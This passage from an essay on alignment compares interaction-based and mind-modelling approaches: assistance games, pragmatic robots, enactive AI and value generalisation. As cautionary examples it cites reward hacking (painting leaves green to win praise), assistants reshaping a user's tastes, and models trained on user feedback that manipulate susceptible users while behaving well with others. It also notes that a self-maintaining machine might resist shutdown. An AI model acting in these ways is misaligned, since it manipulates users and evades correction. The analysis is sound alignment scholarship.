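The mechanisms inside language models suggest one reason for the gap. In the experiments by Prakash and colleagues and by Steele and colleagues, the model stored the information needed to infer each character's beliefs and combined it when a question required it, rather than keeping a record of the beliefs themselves. If nothing in a task prompts a model to consider what Ana believes, it may never work that out, even if it would answer correctly when asked. This is a conjecture, since these studies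 tested answers to questions and not cooperation, but it would fit the earlier finding that cooking agents do better with unfamiliar partners when their training also makes them predict what happens next.

All this makes it harder to choose between modelling minds and interacting well. Even if designers leave beliefs and desires out of a program, the trained system may develop them through practice at interaction wherever success depends on them. An interactionist could accept this and say that such states are part of the skill, and a theory-theorist could accept that nobody had to write them in. They would still disagree about what to call the result, but they could use the same experiments to test whether a particular robot had it.

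Whether a robot learns to track beliefs then depends largely on the situations it is trained in. In kitchens where everyone knows what is in the jars, a robot that tracks beliefs will earn the same reward as one that tracks only the jars, so training won't favour the one that tracks beliefs. The difference will appear only when someone is wrong about what is in the jars, for example because somebody finished the coffee while Ana was out.

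## Could alignment rest on interaction?

Most of the machines described so far learned by watching people or practising alongside them. People behave differently when they want someone to learn. Ana would show a new flatmate where she keeps the spare coffee, and the flatmate would ask what the switch on the grinder does. Some researchers want to base alignment on this kind of interaction, but they disagree about what makes it work. In one approach, the person and the machine reason about each other's minds. The other follows the enactive tradition and tries to make what matters to people matter to the machine.

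### One reward, known to one player

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced the model most researchers now call an assistance game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They pointed out that a robot should not adopt the reward function it infers from watching someone, because a robot that watched Ana drink coffee every morning would then want coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot always aims to maximise Ana's reward, and it has to learn what she finds rewarding.

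The game is a Markov decision process with two players, in which the reward depends on a parameter θ that represents what Ana wants. Both players know the prior probability of each value of θ, but only Ana knows the true value. At each step, both see the state s, Ana takes an action a, the robot takes an action r, and both receive the same reward R(s, a, r; θ). Both earn more when the robot understands what Ana wants, so she has a reason to teach it and it has a reason to learn.

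In one example, Ana can make two items of office supplies. The robot sees what she makes, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. If she ignores the robot, she will make two staples, because they are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1. A robot that assumes she ignored it learns that she prefers staples, but not by how much. Its best guess is that she prefers them strongly, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but the robot concludes that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

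The best demonstration therefore differs from what Ana would do alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that she should make one of each whenever a staple is worth between about 0.45 and 0.55 to her. Ordinary IRL assumes that she acts as if nobody were learning from her, and this assumption fails once she knows the robot is learning.

### Saying something by waiting

If Ana chooses her actions to teach the robot, the robot should interpret them as lessons. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, call such a person pedagogic and such a robot pragmatic. "Pragmatic" comes from the study of language, where a pragmatic listener considers why a speaker chose particular words.

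Suppose Ana wants tomato soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad. Both need tomatoes and toast, but only the salad needs spinach. Ana could add spinach, but she waits. A literal robot assumes that Ana acts as if the robot already knew her goal, so it learns too little from her waiting to change its mind. A pragmatic robot reasons that if Ana wanted salad and knew the robot was unsure, she would have added the spinach, so it infers that she wants soup.

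This seems to start an endless regress, because Ana has to think about what the robot believes, and the robot has to think about what she thinks it believes. Fisac and colleagues avoid it by assuming that Ana is Boltzmann-rational and that the value of her actions depends on the robot's belief b:

P(a | s, b, r, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a, r; θ))

The robot uses this formula to update b after seeing her act. But Q also depends on how the robot will update b, so the method looks for a way for her to act and a way for the robot to interpret her actions that fit each other. The table shows how often simulated pairs cooked the right meal when there were four recipes.

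| Person's rationality | Person ignores the robot's learning, robot is literal | Person teaches, robot is pragmatic |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The comparison changes both the person and the robot, so it doesn't show what a pragmatic robot would gain with someone who isn't teaching. Ana, for example, may have waited only because the phone rang. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in any game where both players share a reward, a literal robot with a pedagogic person does better than a pragmatic robot with a literal person. Mistaking ordinary behavior for teaching does more harm than missing a lesson, so designers who don't know whether people will teach have a reason to choose a literal robot.

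Lazarski and Fisac (2026) reply in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* with a case where a literal robot leaves the person helpless. Ana and a robot are building a shape from blocks and have stacked the first two. Her shape needs two more blocks at the side. The robot assigns 75% probability to another shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. If Ana puts a block at the side, the robot's probability for her shape rises only from 25% to 40%, because the literal robot assumes that someone who wanted the other shape would make the same move half the time. It then puts the last block on top. If she puts her block on top, the robot puts the last one at the side, so she gets the wrong shape either way.

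A pragmatic robot expects someone who wants the other shape to put a block on top, because that is the clearer signal. This signal takes no extra work, because the other shape can be built in either order. The robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean that Ana wants her own shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that in games like this, where each goal has its own signal that takes no extra work, one round of such reasoning gives the best possible result. They argue that pragmatic robots give people more control even when the model of the person is inaccurate. But their proof assumes a perfectly rational person, and they checked it by calculation, not with people. In some cases the person gains so little from signalling that only someone extremely careful would do it.

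### Guessing what the robot thinks

To teach well, Ana has to know what the robot already believes. Fisac and colleagues assumed that she could work this out, with some error. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) models how she does it. Its simulated person starts with 100 guesses about the robot's belief. Each time the robot acts, the person gives more weight to the guesses that make that action likely, and the others tend to drop out.

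With simulated people, this method identified what the person wanted better than three alternatives, and it earned the most reward in the larger cooking tasks. People's estimates of the robot's belief became accurate fastest when they were almost perfectly rational (β = 10), but the robot ended up less sure of what they wanted than when β was 5. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because highly rational people are less inclined to take actions that teach the robot. Even if Ana knows exactly what the robot thinks she wants, the robot can still be wrong.

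In this line of work, modelling more mental states has improved interaction. The first assistance game represented what the person wants, the pragmatic robot added how the person expects it to learn, and the latest version adds the person's estimate of the robot's beliefs.

### Building houses together

Games like these are hard to solve, and until recently researchers had tried them mainly with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person sees a plan of a house and starts building, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan. Each change to a block earns a point if it is correct and loses a point if it is wrong.

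A standard trial-and-error method learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses lost points. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One part of its network predicts which block belongs in each place, another predicts what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses both to plan. With a simulated person, it built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of the trial-and-error method, and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

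The assistant also needed a good simulated person to practise with. Real people finished 80% of the house in ten minutes. Programs that planned how to build it as efficiently as possible finished 99–100% but predicted people's actions badly, while programs that imitated five real players predicted their actions well but finished at most 41%. Planning guided by imitation was the best compromise. This fits the earlier experiments in which people were neither fully rational nor easy to copy from a few recordings.

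Real people who tried the assistants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They particularly liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the player removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

AssistanceZero is good evidence that a machine can cooperate well by predicting a person's goal and next action. It provides little evidence about beliefs, because the players could see the blocks and the plan. Both players also see the state in the original assistance game, so that game, like the empowerment work, leaves out false beliefs about the world.

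*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the same framework to conversation. Its assistant uses a model of the user to decide whether a question is worth asking, weighing the user's effort to read and answer it against the consequences of doing the wrong thing. The researchers tested the assistant with simulated users that differed from its model, which is a fairer test than giving it a perfect model of the user.

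### A helper that models nobody

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an assistance game without mindreading. Suppose Ana puts out a mug or a teapot each morning, and the robot responds by making a drink. Afterwards, both see how much reward they earned. The robot keeps separate records for the mug and the teapot and learns which drink has been earning the most reward with each. It doesn't need to know what either object indicates about her wishes.

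Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true.

This supports interactionists, because the pair develop a shared code without the robot representing what Ana wants. But Ana's part of the method plans for both players, and it rarely changes the plan, so that the robot has time to learn. The robot also sees the true reward after every round, which a value learner usually has to infer. If it had only Ana's smile to learn from, it would misjudge the reward whenever she was mistaken about what was in her cup.

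### Making things matter to the machine

Cannon argues in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* that existing methods all try to specify the goal correctly, including those that keep the machine unsure of its goal. But a goal never lists everything that matters. A machine whose goal is to solve climate change might do so by getting rid of people, because nothing in the goal rules this out, even though people wouldn't consider it a solution.

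On the enactive view, living things don't need such a list, because they have to keep themselves alive. Cannon argues that what a being values depends on what is relevant to it, which in turn depends on what kind of being it is. He concludes that similar beings will share values, and that engineers should therefore make AI as similar to humans as possible. He suggests giving it a body, a place in physical and social surroundings, tools that extend its abilities, and a precarious existence that it has to maintain.

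The weak point is the step from similarity to shared values. Two hungry people with only one loaf of bread fight over it because they both value it. The robot that wants Ana's coffee conflicts with her for the same reason. A machine that has to keep itself going would also have its own reasons to resist being switched off, which is one of the dangers Cannon wants to avoid.

Cannon acknowledges that similarity doesn't guarantee safety, since people have built nuclear weapons to use against one another. He claims only that similar beings will tend to agree about what the problem is. This is plausible, since a robot that could get cold might notice, before Ana shivers, that an open window matters to her, much as toddlers can draw on their own needs. But it would still need a reason to close the window for her. Cannon also sees a trade-off, because the more a machine resembles a person, the less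 it adds to what people can already do. He proposes a set of design principles but reports no system built on them.

### How enactive is reinforcement learning?

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) compare existing AI with four enactive ideas: learning from experience, the inseparability of perception and action, autonomy and embodiment. They think reinforcement learning comes closest, because an agent gathers its own data by acting and judges its actions by their consequences. A system trained on videos of traffic lights might predict that red follows yellow, while an agent that had learned by acting might also know what to do when the light breaks.

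Rafiee and Sutton find that the resemblance is only partial. Reinforcement learning usually treats perception as a stage before action and the body as an implementation detail. The reward comes from designers, not from the agent's own need to survive. Researchers have built agents that reward themselves for improving their predictions or skills, and soft robots whose bodies help control their movement. Rafiee and Sutton want to go further, but they leave open what self-maintenance would mean for a machine. It might involve keeping its battery charged, its hardware intact or its skills up to date.

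It isn't clear that engineers working on alignment should remove the external reward. They may choose it badly, but they also use it to direct a machine towards what Ana wants. A machine that set its own standards would need some other reason to care about hers.

### Wants that form along the way

Davis (2026), in *Interaction-Centered Intelligence*, draws on participatory sense-making to make a more practical proposal. He wants researchers to study how a person and a machine coordinate, adapt and take turns over time, instead of judging the machine by its output alone. Two systems he has worked on, the Drawing Apprentice and the AI Drawing Partner, draw with a person.

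Drawing suits this approach because people often don't know what they want to draw until they have started. If Ana draws a circle and the machine adds ears, she may decide to draw a cat. An assistance game would normally treat the cat as a goal she had from the start, because θ doesn't change. This is a weakness, and the same problem arises with the man who held out an object before deciding whether it was a gift. A defender could say that Ana wanted an enjoyable hour of drawing all along, but this description is so general that it would hardly help the machine choose its next line.

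If interaction helps form what people want, a machine can't learn all of it by working out what they already want. But the machine may still need to represent those wants. If Ana has decided on a cat and her partner keeps drawing a bear, the partner isn't helping her much, because it isn't taking her decision into account.

### Wants that never show

Ana has never shown that she would mind if the robot threw out her late father's letters, because nobody has tried to throw them out. People care about far more than they can show in their actions, so a machine has to predict most of their values from a small sample. Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalisation problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*.

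More interaction would help only a little, because Ana can't demonstrate or even list everything she would mind. De Font-Reaulx proposes that machines infer some of a person's values from others, using a model of how beliefs and desires fit together. If Ana wants to remember her father and believes that nothing else of his survives, the letters probably matter a great deal to her. They may matter less if she thinks she has copies.

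The best enactive reply is that someone who had lost a parent would leave the letters alone without working any of this out. That is probably true, and it shows how much a shared way of life can guide what people do. Language models can also learn from text that people keep such letters. Either background gives the machine a sensible default, but Ana's father was cruel and she has been meaning to burn them. To know that, the machine needs information about Ana in particular.

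### Wants in a person's own terms

John Wentworth (2020) raised another difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People's values are about things in their own model of the world, and they often can't observe those things directly. In his example, a machine shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks which is better. A genocide is taking place in one world, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks the two about equally.

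The same thing can happen with a household robot. Ana wants her plant to be healthy, and she praises the robot when the leaves are green. A robot that learned only from her praise might paint the leaves green to earn it. Its model of the plant might also contain thousands of measurements but nothing that corresponds to "healthy". In that case, even a robot designed to do what she meant could not identify which measurements to change.

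Interactionists can reply that people deal with this all the time. They point at things, use words in front of one another and object when someone has misunderstood. If Ana sees the paint, she will explain that this isn't what she meant. Children learn most of their concepts this way, and there is no reason a machine couldn't learn some the same way, although people can correct only the mistakes they notice.

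In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane and colleagues (2023) study this problem in IRL. They show that a learner can systematically misjudge a person's values if it ignores which concepts that person is using, and they propose inferring concepts and values together. They also found that people consider the concepts someone is using when they interpret that person's actions. So the most direct remedy again adds to the learner's model of the person.

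### People who aren't there

A robot can't ask Ana's future grandchildren what they want, or take turns with someone in another country who will breathe the smoke from a factory the robot helps to run. In an assistance game with one person, everyone else counts only as much as that person cares about them. The experiments in which assistants trapped or froze a bystander show that this can harm even someone in the same room.

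One reply is that somebody else can speak for people who can't speak for themselves. Parents do this for babies, and courts appoint guardians. But a good guardian has to consider what the absent person needs or would want, which still requires thinking about that person's mind without interacting with them.

Cannon's proposal handles this objection better than the other interactionist ones because it relies on the machine's similarity to people rather than on contact with them. A machine that needed clean air would not have to meet future people to know that they will need it too. This works for basic needs, but future people may also have tastes and ideals that nobody alive shares. Methods that model beliefs and desires lack evidence about these too, so the objection counts against every method of value learning, though it is worse for one that depends on interacting with people.

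### Changing what people want

An assistant can make an interaction go smoothly by learning what a user wants, or by changing what the user wants to something easier to provide. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models the second possibility as a Markov decision process in which an action can change the reward function as well as the state.

Suppose Ana gets 6 points of enjoyment from an evening of reading and 4 from an evening of short videos. After seven evenings of videos, her tastes would change, and she would get 10 points from videos and 2 from reading. Over 30 evenings, she would get 180 points if she only read. If she only watched videos, she would get 258, with 28 in the first seven evenings and 230 in the rest. An assistant that maximizes her enjoyment as she feels it at the time will therefore show her videos and change her tastes. Judged by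 her original tastes, the 30 evenings of videos are worth only 120 points.

If practising the piano bores her at first, always using her original standards would also stop the robot from helping her come to love it. The paper compares eight ways to define alignment when preferences change, and finds that each either permits influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious. It also shows that existing training methods can reward questionable influence without anyone intending it.

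Williams and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate susceptible ones. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

Assistance games reduce one of these incentives, because the assistant earns reward for meeting the person's goal rather than for winning approval. But they usually assume that the goal can't change. The guarantee that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove lets Ana want different things on different days, but only if earlier rounds don't affect what she wants. They also show that learning has basic limits without this condition. Measuring the quality of the interaction, as Davis recommends, would not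 be enough either, because a machine that gets someone hooked may score well on engagement and coordination.

Enactivists can fairly answer that every friendship changes what people want, and that nobody should try to prevent this. De Jaegher and Di Paolo also count an encounter as a social interaction only if both sides keep their autonomy. This is the right kind of standard, but someone still has to apply it. A robot might tell Ana about a concert that she comes to love, or wear down her objections to a subscription until she is glad to have it. She ends up pleased in both cases, so to tell them apart, the robot would have to consider whether she would still be pleased if she knew how it had changed her mind. For that, it would need to know what she believes about what it did.
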